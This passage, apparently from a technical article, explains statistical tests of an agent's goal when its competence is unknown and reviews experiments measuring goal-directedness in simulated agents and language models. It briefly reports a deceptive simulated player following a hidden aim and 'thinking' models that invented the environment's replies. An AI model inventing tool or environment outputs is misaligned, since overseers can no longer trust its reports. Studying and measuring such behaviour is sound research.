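A single competence level can't always represent the null. The trembling agent from earlier wants A most and B almost as much, but picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. No single Boltzmann agent with that goal behaves this way. But a lottery that draws a perfect agent with 40% probability and a random one with 60% gives exactly the same probabilities for the next pick. The projection of one pick is therefore the trembling agent itself, and the evidence stays at 1. A bet on a single pick that is fair or unfavorable for every Boltzmann agent with the goal can't gain on average against the trembling agent.

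Universal inference does gain against it, because the method requires a single β to explain the entire record. That gain is misleading here, since the agent does have the goal. But if the agent did not have the goal, the inability to gain from single picks would hide a real difference, as it did in some of Hao and Grünwald's normal models.

Projecting the entire record at once avoids this weakness, but it is harder. The tester has to find the best weights over all competence levels for records of a given length, and then find them again for each other length. Hao and Grünwald solve it exactly for normal distributions when the alternative has more spread than the null. The closest mixture then draws the unknown mean from another normal distribution, whose variance is

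(alternative variance − null variance) / number of observations

so the weights change with every observation. The e-value for 21 observations therefore isn't necessarily the e-value for 20 multiplied by a fair bet on the last one. This is why the sequence of optimal e-values need not form an e-process, although each of them is valid at its own sample size.

Hao and Grünwald prove that, under regularity conditions, when the alternative is itself a mixture, the best null weights in long records are approximately the same as the alternative's weights. Where it applies, this result seems to support the ordinary Bayes factor, which may average over both hypotheses with the same weights. It doesn't apply to the three boxes because, like their comparison of growth rates, it requires one summary of the data to suit both hypotheses.

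### The same false-rejection rate at every level of a grid

Most e-values for a composite null protect some agents in the null more than others. The ratio to the random agent averages 1 when the agent is random but less when it is a skilled A-seeker, so the test is more conservative for more skilled agents. The conditional e-value averages exactly 1 at every β, but its distribution still depends on β, because a skilled A-seeker makes few picks that the tester can bet on.

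A statistic is pivotal if its whole distribution is the same under every null distribution. A pivotal e-value would make the false-rejection rate identical at every competence level. He and Cheng (2026), in *Asymptotically Lossless Exact and Pivotal E-Values*, ask how much growth a tester has to give up for this, if the null is a finite list of distributions and the alternative is known. A grid of competence levels is such a list. They prove that the loss per observation disappears as the sample grows. The best e-value that is pivotal and averages exactly 1 under every null distribution has a growth rate that approaches

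the smallest divergence between the alternative and any distribution on the list

which is also the upper limit for tests that are not pivotal.

He and Cheng's proof converts long records into a series of yes-or-no signals. A "yes" has the same tiny probability under every distribution in the grid, but is almost certain under the alternative. The signals therefore have a single distribution across the whole grid, which eliminates the nuisance parameter. No one-to-one recoding could do this to the Boltzmann family. He and Cheng's conversion is not one-to-one, since it can merge many different records into one signal, and it needs random numbers to adjust the probabilities.

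For goal tests, this proves that such e-values exist but does not provide a usable method. The guarantee covers only the levels on the grid, for a sample size fixed in advance. The theorem also assumes that the data contain continuous randomness unrelated to the hypotheses. Picks among three boxes contain no such randomness, so a tester would have to add a random number.

In the three-box example, the tester can get a pivotal e-value more easily by offering only B and C. An A-seeker of any competence then chooses each with probability 1/2, so the evidence has the same distribution at every β. Unlike He and Cheng's conversion, this method needs no grid or added randomness. It also works under optional stopping.

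### Maximizing over a confidence set

A tester may know enough about an agent to exclude some competence levels, but not enough to determine β. To use such knowledge, Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed in 1994 taking the largest p-value over a confidence set for the nuisance parameter, instead of over its whole range, and adding the probability that the set misses the true value.

The same idea works with likelihood ratios. To keep false rejections below 5%, the tester can divide the budget as follows:

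- 1% for the chance that the confidence set misses the agent's true β
- 4% for the chance that the evidence crosses the threshold although the set contains it

The denominator is now the largest likelihood over the confidence set. If the true β is in the set, the evidence can't exceed the ordinary likelihood ratio against the true distribution, so the probability that it ever reaches 25 is at most 4%. Adding the 1% chance that the set misses the true β gives a total false-rejection probability of at most 5%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 25 therefore lets the tester ignore competence levels outside the set.

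Suppose the tester first gives the agent a known goal and watches forty picks, a number fixed in advance. The agent picks the right box 28 times. An agent that picks the right box half the time or less has at most a 0.8% chance of doing this well, so a 99% confidence set excludes all such agents. If competence carries over to the new goal, an A-seeker must now pick A at least half the time. The evidence against G from the twenty picks rises from 47 to about 1,870.

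Plugging in an estimate of β from the calibration picks did not protect nearly random agents in this way. Using a confidence set for β does protect them, because they rarely perform well enough for the set to exclude their true β. The 5% limit therefore holds at every competence level if the agent is equally competent at both goals.

Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2025), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, call their version of this idea localized universal inference. It produces an approximate e-value, which they define by two error allowances, ε and δ. Under every null distribution and for every number t,

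average of min(evidence, t) ≤ 1 + ε + δt

Equivalently, the average is at most 1 + ε after excluding some event of probability at most δ. In the calibration example, ε is 0 and δ is 1%, because the excluded event is that the confidence set misses the true value.

Dividing the inequality by t shows that the chance of the evidence reaching t is at most (1 + ε)/t + δ. With δ at 1%, this bound is 4% + 1% for t = 25, and it never falls below 1%, however high t is. So evidence of 1,870 from this test does not justify rejection at a level of 0.1%, although it would if it came from an exact e-process. A tester who multiplies the results of several sessions, each with a new confidence set, also has to add up the δs.

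### What a sequential version needs

If the confidence set comes from earlier data and stays fixed, the tester can stop the main test at any time. Updating the set during the test requires a confidence sequence, a series of sets with at least a 99% chance that every one of them contains the true β. If the tester instead recomputed an ordinary 99% set after every pick, the chance that at least one set missed β would be far above 1%.

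Even a valid confidence sequence may not help if it uses the same picks as the test. The natural choice keeps every β that fits the record reasonably well. That set always includes the best-fitting β, so the largest likelihood doesn't change, and the tester has raised the threshold to 25 without any benefit.

The set helps only if it depends on a feature of the record that reveals competence whichever goal is true. A t-test has such a feature, because the scatter of a darts player's throws around their own average measures her accuracy wherever she is aiming. In the three-box example, the obvious choice is the frequency of C, which falls as competence rises under both goals, but it contains little information. Suppose a B-seeker picks B 60% of the time and C 20%. A random agent would pick C 33% of the time. It takes more than a hundred picks to rule out the random agent at the 1% level from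 the Cs alone, whereas ordinary universal inference rejects G after about thirty.

Testing many agents at once also provides information about their competence. Ignatiadis and colleagues study an analogous problem with many t-tests, each with its own unknown variance. They estimate the distribution of the variances and use that estimate in every test. This produces compound e-values, which means that when K hypotheses are tested, the expected e-values of the true null hypotheses add up to at most K. One of them may therefore average more than 1 if others average less. Because the distribution is estimated, this guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of hypotheses grows.

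A similar method for goals could estimate from hundreds of agents how competence varies among them. The standard procedure for compound e-values limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. It doesn't limit the error rate for each agent separately, so the test could still have a high chance of rejecting an unusually clumsy agent's true goal.

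## What if competence differs between situations or changes during the test?

So far β has been the same for every pick, but real agents learn, get tired, and find some problems harder than others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) therefore makes β a function of the agent's current state, because the state is often the best available sign that the agent is in a noisy or unfamiliar situation.

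Learning adds another difficulty, because an agent still finding out what the boxes contain acts on its current estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann formula is not a model of learning. They apply it to the learner's estimates of the rewards and assume separately that these estimates approach the true values. An A-seeker that starts out believing the prize is in B will pick B more often than A. Letting β change at every pick accounts for changes in reliability but not for this mistaken belief, because no β ≥ 0 produces that behavior.

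### Choosing well and executing well

A dart can land in a bad place because the player chose a poor target or because she threw badly. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, estimate both skills from the landing points alone. Their method, JEEDS (joint estimation of execution and decision-making skill), has two unknowns, the scatter of the throws and the rationality parameter for the choice of target.

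The observer starts with a grid of combinations of the two, 33 by 33 for an ordinary dartboard, all equally plausible. After each throw, the observer calculates how probable that throw was under each combination. For every possible target, the observer multiplies the probability that such a player would aim there by the probability that the throw would then land where it did, and adds up the results. The observer then multiplies the combination's weight by this total.

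Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tried this on simulated players who each threw 1,000 darts at a board whose point values changed before every throw. The players' scatter, measured as a standard deviation, ranged from about 3 to 150 millimeters. The table gives the typical error in the estimated scatter (the square root of the mean squared error) for JEEDS and two simpler methods. One keeps separate beliefs about the two skills instead of beliefs about combinations. The other assumes the player always chooses the best target and infers her scatter from her average score.

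| Simulated player | JEEDS | Separate beliefs | Best target assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always chooses the best target | 5 mm | 7 mm | 4 mm |
| Boltzmann choice | 6 mm | 26 mm | 26 mm |
| Best target or a random one | 7 mm | 26 mm | 20 mm |
| Deceptive | 15 mm | 19 mm | 26 mm |

The deceptive player accepts a fixed share of the best possible score and, among the targets that provide at least that share, picks the one farthest from the best target. JEEDS does worst on this player, who follows a hidden aim instead of making random mistakes. For the other imperfect players, JEEDS is much more accurate than the other methods, and it loses little accuracy when the player is perfect.

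The estimates of decision-making skill were much less accurate. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera measured this skill on a scale from 0% (choosing targets at random) to 100% (always choosing the best target). For Boltzmann players on the shuffled board, the typical error was about 35 percentage points. If the true percentages were spread evenly, guessing 50% every time would give an error of 29 points. The estimates were better for players with little scatter, because wide scatter makes it harder to tell where a player was aiming. In a version of the real game, where players try to reduce a score of 201 to exactly zero, the error was only 9 points.

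They also applied the method to Major League Baseball pitchers from the 2021 season, using the ten who gave up the fewest walks per inning and the ten who gave up the most. They estimated each pitcher's accuracy from the locations of his fastballs. The estimated scatter was 0.64 to 0.73 feet in the low-walk group and 0.75 to 0.97 feet in the high-walk group, so JEEDS separated the groups perfectly without any data on walks. This is encouraging, though the groups came from opposite extremes. In the ranking by decision-making skill, however, six of the top ten pitchers were from the high-walk group, and there is no independent measure to show whether this is real.

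JEEDS assumes the reward is known. A goal test would need to fit both skills separately for each candidate goal. Decision-making skill corresponds to β, and its estimates in these experiments were poor, which is another reason not to treat an estimate of β as its true value.

### Skill that changes over time

JEEDS assumes that both skills stay constant. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald dropped this assumption in their later method, Monte Carlo skill estimation. The observer keeps 1,000 guesses about the player instead of a fixed grid. Each guess specifies the scatter in two directions, the correlation between them and the rationality parameter. The observer reweights the guesses after each throw, and from time to time discards unlikely ones, copies likely ones and adds new random ones. Small random changes to the guesses let them follow a player whose skill drifts.

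In simulations of 100 throws, some players switched abruptly between accurate and inaccurate throwing during the middle third. JEEDS's error jumped and never fully recovered, because it weighted old throws as much as new ones. The newer method's error jumped less and recovered quickly. When skill changed a little with every throw, both methods had difficulty. The newer one was still more accurate, but its error kept growing until the end.

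Such estimates can depend heavily on the model, as they did for six baseball pitchers. When Jacob deGrom aims a fastball at the exact middle of the strike zone, JEEDS implies a 54% chance that he hits the zone, and the newer method implies 98%. For Tanner Scott, who gave up about six times as many walks per inning, the figures are 41% and 90%, and the true values are unknown for both pitchers.

### Mistakes in planning

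Some errors come from limited planning and don't look like noise. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. Both the search and its length are random, but the agent follows the resulting plan faithfully.

In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realizing that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. The agent wants the gem the whole time, and every step follows from a plan to get it.

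Boltzmann noise is a poor model of shortsighted planning because it treats each bad step as a separate mistake. For any β ≥ 0, an action worth less than the average of the available actions is no more likely than under random choice. With four possible actions at each step, ten such actions in a row have a probability of at most one in a million, even if β changes at every step. But an agent with a shortsighted plan may be quite likely to take the same ten actions, since one planning error produces all of them. A test that allows only for Boltzmann noise could therefore reject the agent's true goal with great confidence.

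Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their planning model with Boltzmann-based inference on ten paths, six of which involved detours or failure. Eight people watched the same paths and judged which gem the agent wanted. The planning model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model's. In one case the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested that it wanted the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because it treats undoing earlier steps as fairly ordinary noise.

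The results are more mixed for accuracy than for agreement with the eight people. Three quarters of the way through a path in the gem maze, the planning model ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. A practical Boltzmann method scored 33%, no better than chance, mainly because its calculations hadn't converged. A version that knew in advance which states to calculate reached 80%. On paths from five human players, the planning model reached 79%.

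To protect planners like these, the tester has to add limited planning to the null hypothesis as a separate kind of mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) combines several kinds of mistake in one model. The modeled agent may discount the future, look only one step ahead on some decisions, choose imprecisely, repeat its last action or ignore the values entirely. The paper fits these tendencies together with the agent's preferences, and the combined model predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning.

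### Why refitting one β is no longer enough

Suppose the Boltzmann model is right but β may differ from pick to pick. Universal inference with a single refitted β then loses its guarantee, because its proof relies on the maximization including the true β. If β varies, the true sequence of values can fit the record better than any constant β.

For example, an A-seeker might always pick A on odd rounds and pick at random among A, B and C on even rounds. A typical record of ten picks is A B A C A A A B A C. Its true probability is (1/3)^5, because only the five even rounds involve chance. Under the best constant β, the agent would pick A 60% of the time, and the record would be 55 times less probable. A tester whose forecasts happened to follow the odd–even pattern would have evidence of 55 against G, even though the agent wants A.

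The tester doesn't have to guess the pattern in advance. Suppose the agent picks A 90% of the time on easy rounds and 40% on hard ones, and the tester's forecasts use a separate frequency for each kind of round, estimated from the picks so far. If the two kinds are equally common, the evidence against the true goal grows by about 0.15 per pick on the logarithmic scale. The evidence itself typically reaches 20 at around 40 picks, including the picks needed to estimate the frequencies.

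Random variation in β can also lead a test to reject the true goal when a second-best option has value. For example, universal inference rejected the true goal of the trembling agent discussed earlier, which is also a Boltzmann agent whose β switches at random between infinity and 0.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with coins. Its null hypothesis is that a coin has a constant but unknown bias. If the tester correctly predicts that heads and tails will alternate, universal inference gives evidence of 64 against this hypothesis after six tosses. That is strong evidence against a constant bias, but a coin whose bias switches between 0 and 1 with each toss would produce the sequence every time.

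They also prove that if every bet in a series is fair or unfavorable under every constant bias, given what has happened so far, then the bets remain fair or unfavorable when the bias changes at any time, even in response to earlier tosses. This result is useless for coins, because a coin that can change its bias freely can produce any sequence, so no such series of bets can ever make money. It helps in goal tests because A-seekers are more restricted and never favor B, however their β changes.

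### Two bets that survive in the three-box example

Betting on B against C at even odds, and ignoring every A, remains valid for any sequence of β because the even odds are fair on every pick. On the usual twenty picks (A 3 times, B 14 times, C 3 times), with forecasts only from B-seekers, the evidence against G is still 18.

The bet on a B-seeker against the random agent remains valid for any sequence of β ≥ 0, because it too is fair or unfavorable on every pick, and it still gives 78. The β at each pick can depend on the earlier picks, the agent's mood or even the tester's forecasts. If β can fall below 0, only the bet on B against C is valid. If the tester uses a competence floor instead of the random agent, the agent has to stay above the floor on every pick.

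By the same reasoning, universal inference with a single refitted β remains valid in this case. Its denominator is never smaller than the random agent's likelihood, so when the forecasts come only from B-seekers, its evidence never exceeds that of the second bet. It failed against the alternating A-seeker only because the forecasts could follow that agent's pattern, which no B-seeker with β ≥ 0 would produce.

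Refitting a separate β for every pick is also valid, but it discards most of the evidence. It treats each A as the choice of a perfect agent, with probability 1, and each B or C as the choice of a random agent, with probability 1/3. On the twenty picks, this reduces the evidence from 78 to 2.9. If a B-seeker picks B 60% of the time, the evidence shrinks by 0.07 per pick on average, so the test may never reject G. For the same B-seeker, the bet against the random agent grows by 0.148 per pick, and it protects the same A-seekers from false rejection.

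Neither bet covers an agent that tends to repeat its choices, a tendency included in the model of Abels and colleagues. An A-seeker that happens to pick B and then sticks with it for a while will look like a B-seeker, although it doesn't prefer B to C.

### How much should a goal be able to excuse?

A tester can choose how much variation in competence to allow. The strictest option is one β for the whole test, and the most permissive is one β per pick. One β per type of task is a compromise, for which the tester multiplies the largest likelihoods for the separate types. Allowing more patterns of competence protects more true goals from false rejection, but it also makes false goals harder to reject, because changes in competence can account for more of the choices that count against them.

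The number of extra picks needed depends on how the goals differ. The table gives the theoretical minimum for the average number of picks at α = 5%. In the last row, two jobs come up equally often, each with a right and a wrong option. Under the goal being tested, both jobs matter equally, but the agent cares three times as much about the second and has β = 1.

| What the agent wants | Goal under test | One β | One β per job | One β per pick |
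| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only B, which it picks 60% of the time | Only A has value | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A most and B almost as much (1, 0.9 and 0), with β = 3 | Only A has value | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Only A, which it picks 60% of the time | A is worth 1, B 0.9 and C nothing | 34 | 34 | no number is enough |
| The second job to go well, three times as much as the first | Both jobs matter equally | 60 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

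In the first two rows, the extra freedom costs nothing. The agent favors B over C, and no A-seeker does that at any β.

In the third row, the agent picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, as the trembling agent did. A jumping β can therefore explain its choices under the wrong goal, so a test that is valid for every sequence of β has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting that goal. The second and third rows have the same two goals with their roles exchanged. A tester who allows a different β for each pick can rule out "only A has value" when B matters too, but can't rule out "B matters too" when only A has value.

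In the last row, the agent gets the first job right 73% of the time and the second 95%. If β is the same for both jobs, the second must matter more to the agent, but if β can differ between jobs, the agent may just be better at the second one.

People seem to judge others against a stable baseline. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, found that observers quickly learn how a particular agent tends to move and discount those quirks when they interpret its actions. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how efficient the agent usually was, not on the path's absolute efficiency. An observer who let the baseline change at every step could dismiss every such movement as clumsiness.

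Using one β per task type makes sense when the tester can define the types by something other than the agent's choices, such as the menu or a time limit, and expects competence to be steady within each type. The tester has to fix the types in advance. Otherwise someone defending a proposed goal can label a round as hard because the agent chose badly in it, which amounts to using one β per pick. Abels and colleagues do something similar to using one β per type when they fit decision-making tendencies separately in three games. Models fitted in one game still helped predict choices in the others, which is some evidence that the preferences carry over, though it is not evidence about error rates.

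If the tester controls the menus, a better design can make these assumptions unnecessary. In the two-job example, the tester can make the agent choose which job will go well. An agent that values the jobs equally picks each half the time at any β, so a bet at even odds is valid however the agent's competence varies. The agent that cares three times as much about the second job picks it 88% of the time if its β is 1, and the minimum number of picks falls to about nine.

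## What have experiments on artificial agents measured so far?

A complete test specifies a goal, treats the agent's competence as unknown, compares the goal with a rival, and limits false rejections no matter how often the tester checks the data. The closest experiments on artificial agents each meet some of these requirements. A test of hypothesized behavior can reject a hypothesis but has no competence parameter, while a measure called MEG fits a rationality parameter, β, but never rejects a goal. Two studies of language models measure skill but assume the goal is known.

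### Rejecting a hypothesized behavior

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a test, which first appeared in 2015, that an agent can use to check its hypothesis about how another agent behaves. The hypothesis can be any program that assigns each action a probability based on everything that has happened so far. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) explains why Bayesian beliefs over a list of possible behaviors can't replace such a test. Bayesian updating only compares the behaviors on the list, so the agent can become confident in one of them even if all are wrong.

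The test works as follows:

1. Record the other agent's actions.
2. Draw an imaginary record by sampling an action from the hypothesis at every step.
3. Score both records at every step for how well they fit the hypothesis so far, and average the differences between the two scores. This average is the test statistic.
4. Draw some further imaginary records, calculate the same statistic for each, and fit a curve to the results. The curve shows which values to expect if the hypothesis is correct.
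5. Divide the height of the curve at the real record's statistic by the height of its peak. Reject the hypothesis if the result is below α.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the statistic is often lopsided early on.

The tester chooses the scores. One score takes the chosen action's probability under the hypothesis, divides it by the highest probability of any action at that moment, and averages the results over time. If the hypothesis is that the agent seeks A with β = 1, each A scores 1 and each B or C scores 0.37. The usual twenty picks (A 3 times, B 14 times, C 3 times) average 0.46, whereas a real A-seeker with β = 1 would average 0.73. A second score also uses the probability of each chosen action, and a third compares how often the agent took each action with that action's average probability under the hypothesis.

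Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents that drew each action from randomly generated probabilities. Each setting had 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, and the hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. With α at 1% and 50 further imaginary records, the test decided correctly at nearly 100% of the steps with most combinations of scores, even when agents had 20 available actions. The test failed when it used only the third score, because the overall action frequencies of any two such agents become alike over time.

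This accuracy is the share of time steps at which the test was right, not the chance that it ever rejects a correct hypothesis. A test that rejected a correct hypothesis at 100 of the 10,000 steps in every interaction would be 99% accurate, but a tester who stopped at the first rejection would reject the correct hypothesis every time.

The paper's guarantee is also only asymptotic. The statistic eventually follows a normal distribution, which the fitted curve can represent. The proof treats the scores at successive steps as independent, which is doubtful because each score includes all the earlier actions, but the conclusion still seems to hold for scores that average over actions. Even a perfectly fitted curve would control the false-rejection rate for only a single look. At α = 1% with a normal curve, that rate is just 0.24%, because step 5 compares heights instead of tail areas. Over 10,000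 looks, a rough normal approximation puts the chance of at least one false rejection at just under 2%. That is still small, but it grows with further looks and the test doesn't bound it. The hypothesis already gives a probability for every action, so the tester could put those probabilities in the denominator of an e-process and bound the chance of a false rejection at every stopping time.

The hypothesis here is one fixed behavior, so testing a goal would require a further change. The tester would have to test the goal at every competence level and reject it only if every level is rejected. In the three-box example, the hardest level to reject is the random agent. The first two scores are useless there, because they always equal 1 when the hypothesis makes all actions equally probable.

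In a second set of experiments, the agents adapted to each other in 78 simple two-player games. The test kept most correct hypotheses but also failed to reject many wrong ones. Some agents were decision trees whose branches depended on the other player's past actions, and the test could not detect an error in a branch that the game never reached. Detection improved, especially for the decision trees, when the tester's own agent played at random, because random play reached more branches. Detection stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which differed only slightly in their action probabilities.

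### Scoring a goal at its best-fitting β

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, come closer to a goal hypothesis. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal predicts an agent's choices better than chance does:

MEG = (highest average log-probability of the choices under the goal, over all β) − (average log-probability under random choice)

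For a task with several steps, the log-probabilities are summed over the whole run and measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The Boltzmann agent that predicts the mouse best also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2, or 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

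0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Under random choice the expected log-probability is log ½ = −0.69, so maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MEG is therefore the expected logarithm of a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR), with the random agent as the null hypothesis. On the usual twenty picks, goal H scores 0.28 nats per pick. Multiplying by 20 gives 5.6, the logarithm of the earlier GLR of 269.

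Like the GLR, MEG is estimated by fitting β to the same runs it scores, which pushes the estimate up. MacDermott and colleagues describe the estimate from a set of recorded runs as unbiased, but that holds only for a fixed β. A mouse that moves at random has a true MEG of zero, but its estimated MEG after twenty moves averages about 0.026, because any imbalance between the two directions counts as a slight preference.

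MEG allows negative β, so an agent that systematically avoids a goal can score as high as one that pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently finding it. They mention the option of giving worse-than-random agents a negative score, but keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

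A goal test has to exclude negative β, because allowing it gives the agent in the twenty picks a score of 0.087 for "wants A" even though the agent mostly avoids A. A tester can compare two goals by subtracting their scores, since the random agent cancels out. With negative β allowed, the GLR of H to G on these picks is 48 instead of 269.

The method extends to agents that plan over many steps. MacDermott and colleagues use a planning formula in which the expected log-probability has a single peak in β, so a simple uphill search finds the best β. The earlier planning example had two peaks because it used a different model of how an agent anticipates its own mistakes.

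### A true reward that predicts badly

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than it intended. The agent receives a reward of 10 for each step in a goal square, −10 for each step on the cliff and −1 for each step anywhere else.

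"Measuring Goal-Directedness" calculated maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the true reward, then for the best reward that a small neural network could find. Some agents acted optimally in versions of a gridworld with one to four goal squares. Others were trembling agents, which took a fixed share of their actions at random.

| Agent | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted reward |
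| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG falls as the goal becomes easier, because more ways of behaving achieve it and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The scores for the true reward mostly fit this conclusion, although they rise slightly between three and four goal squares. The score for the fitted reward stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the true reward does.

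The row for 10% random actions is more troubling for a goal test. The agent pursues the true reward and makes only occasional mistakes, but the fitted reward predicts its behavior better by nearly 24 nats per run. A tester who used the fitted reward, learned from earlier runs, as the rival would need only 3.0 nats to reject the true one, so a single new run would usually be enough. The fitted reward probably predicts better because the agent trembles while MEG assumes Boltzmann choice, and under the true reward some mistakes lose far more reward than others. The neural network can find a reward under which the mistakes lose about the same amount.

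In the first row, the fitted reward scores below the true one, although a search over rewards should have been able to match it. The search can stop at a local peak, and MacDermott and colleagues say that it gives only a lower bound. A lower bound is acceptable for a score but not for the denominator of an e-process.

### Why a score is not a test

A MEG of 0.19 can come from a mouse that went toward the cheese 4 times out of 5, or 40 times out of 50. The first record is 2.6 times as probable under the best-fitting cheese-seeker as under random choice, and the second is about 15,000 times as probable. A random mouse scores at least 0.19 in 37.5% of five-move records, and in half of those it mostly moves away from the cheese. It scores that high in only about one in 42,000 fifty-move records. The score alone therefore does not determine an error rate. To get one, a tester would have to multiply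 the score by the number of choices and compare the result with a threshold high enough to allow for the fitted β.

A high MEG score does not mean that the tested goal is the right one, because MEG compares a goal with random choice, and several goals can beat random choice on the same record. If the tester can pick any utility function over the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

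### Measuring skill separately in language models

Fitting β lets MEG recognize a clumsy agent's goal, but the score still rises with competence. The mouse with 0.19 nats may want the cheese as much as the mouse with 0.69. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove skill from the measure by comparing a model with what its own abilities should allow:

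goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Each block is 5 to 10 cm tall. The model may measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

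To test how accurately the model measures, the experimenters separately ask it for the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 16.25 cm. If the simulated builder's towers average 16.2 cm and the model's average 15.9 cm, they beat a random pair by 1.2 cm and 0.9 cm respectively, so the model scores 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

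In the other tasks, the model must divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers, build those towers while some of its actions fail and irrelevant text interrupts it, or do all this without knowing the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. They left out "thinking" models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not carry over to newer systems.

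Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Longer conversations don't fully explain the decline. When the experimenters led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves.

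Unlike the other measures, this method estimates competence from outside the main task. But it takes the goal from the prompt and doesn't compare it with alternatives, such as "build a tall tower, but don't spend long on it". Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish on time, so a low score could reflect a second goal rather than weak pursuit of the first.

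Their confidence intervals are for a fixed number of runs, not for continuous monitoring. They also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened mainly with the smaller models. Excluding these runs may matter little for an average score, but a goal test can't exclude runs because of what the agent did in them.

### When a competence floor doesn't transfer

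Skill tasks like these could be used to set a competence floor, as the forty picks toward a known goal were in the earlier example with a 99% confidence set and a threshold of 25. The error limit holds only if the agent's competence stays at or above that floor in the main test, and the measured drop suggests that language models may fall below it.

Suppose a model wants the taller of two blocks, which are 8 and 7 cm tall. With the measurement noise from the tower task, it picks correctly 97% of the time if it measures each block four times, but 83% of the time if it measures each once. In the skill task it measures each block four times and gets 97 out of 100 choices right, which excludes a success rate of 90% or lower. In the main test it measures each block once. If the tester learns the forecasts from the record, the evidence against "wants the taller block" grows by about 0.025 per choice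 in the long run, so the test is certain to reject this true goal eventually, on average after somewhat more than 200 choices.

If the model makes less effort in the skill task than in the main test, the floor is lower than it could be, and the test is slower but still valid. Everitt and colleagues' measure relies on the opposite pattern, because they assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. The more often that assumption holds, the riskier it is to take a floor from small tasks. A safer skill task would be as long and complicated as the main test, with a goal that isn't in doubt.

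### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also warn that limited capability can look like a lack of goal-directedness. They studied one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated to a goal square in fully visible grids. They used ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

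The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. A wrong move adds at most two steps in a grid of any size, so a Boltzmann agent with a constant β should choose about equally well in small and large grids. A test on this model would probably need a separate β for each grid size.

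Some grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In another design, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

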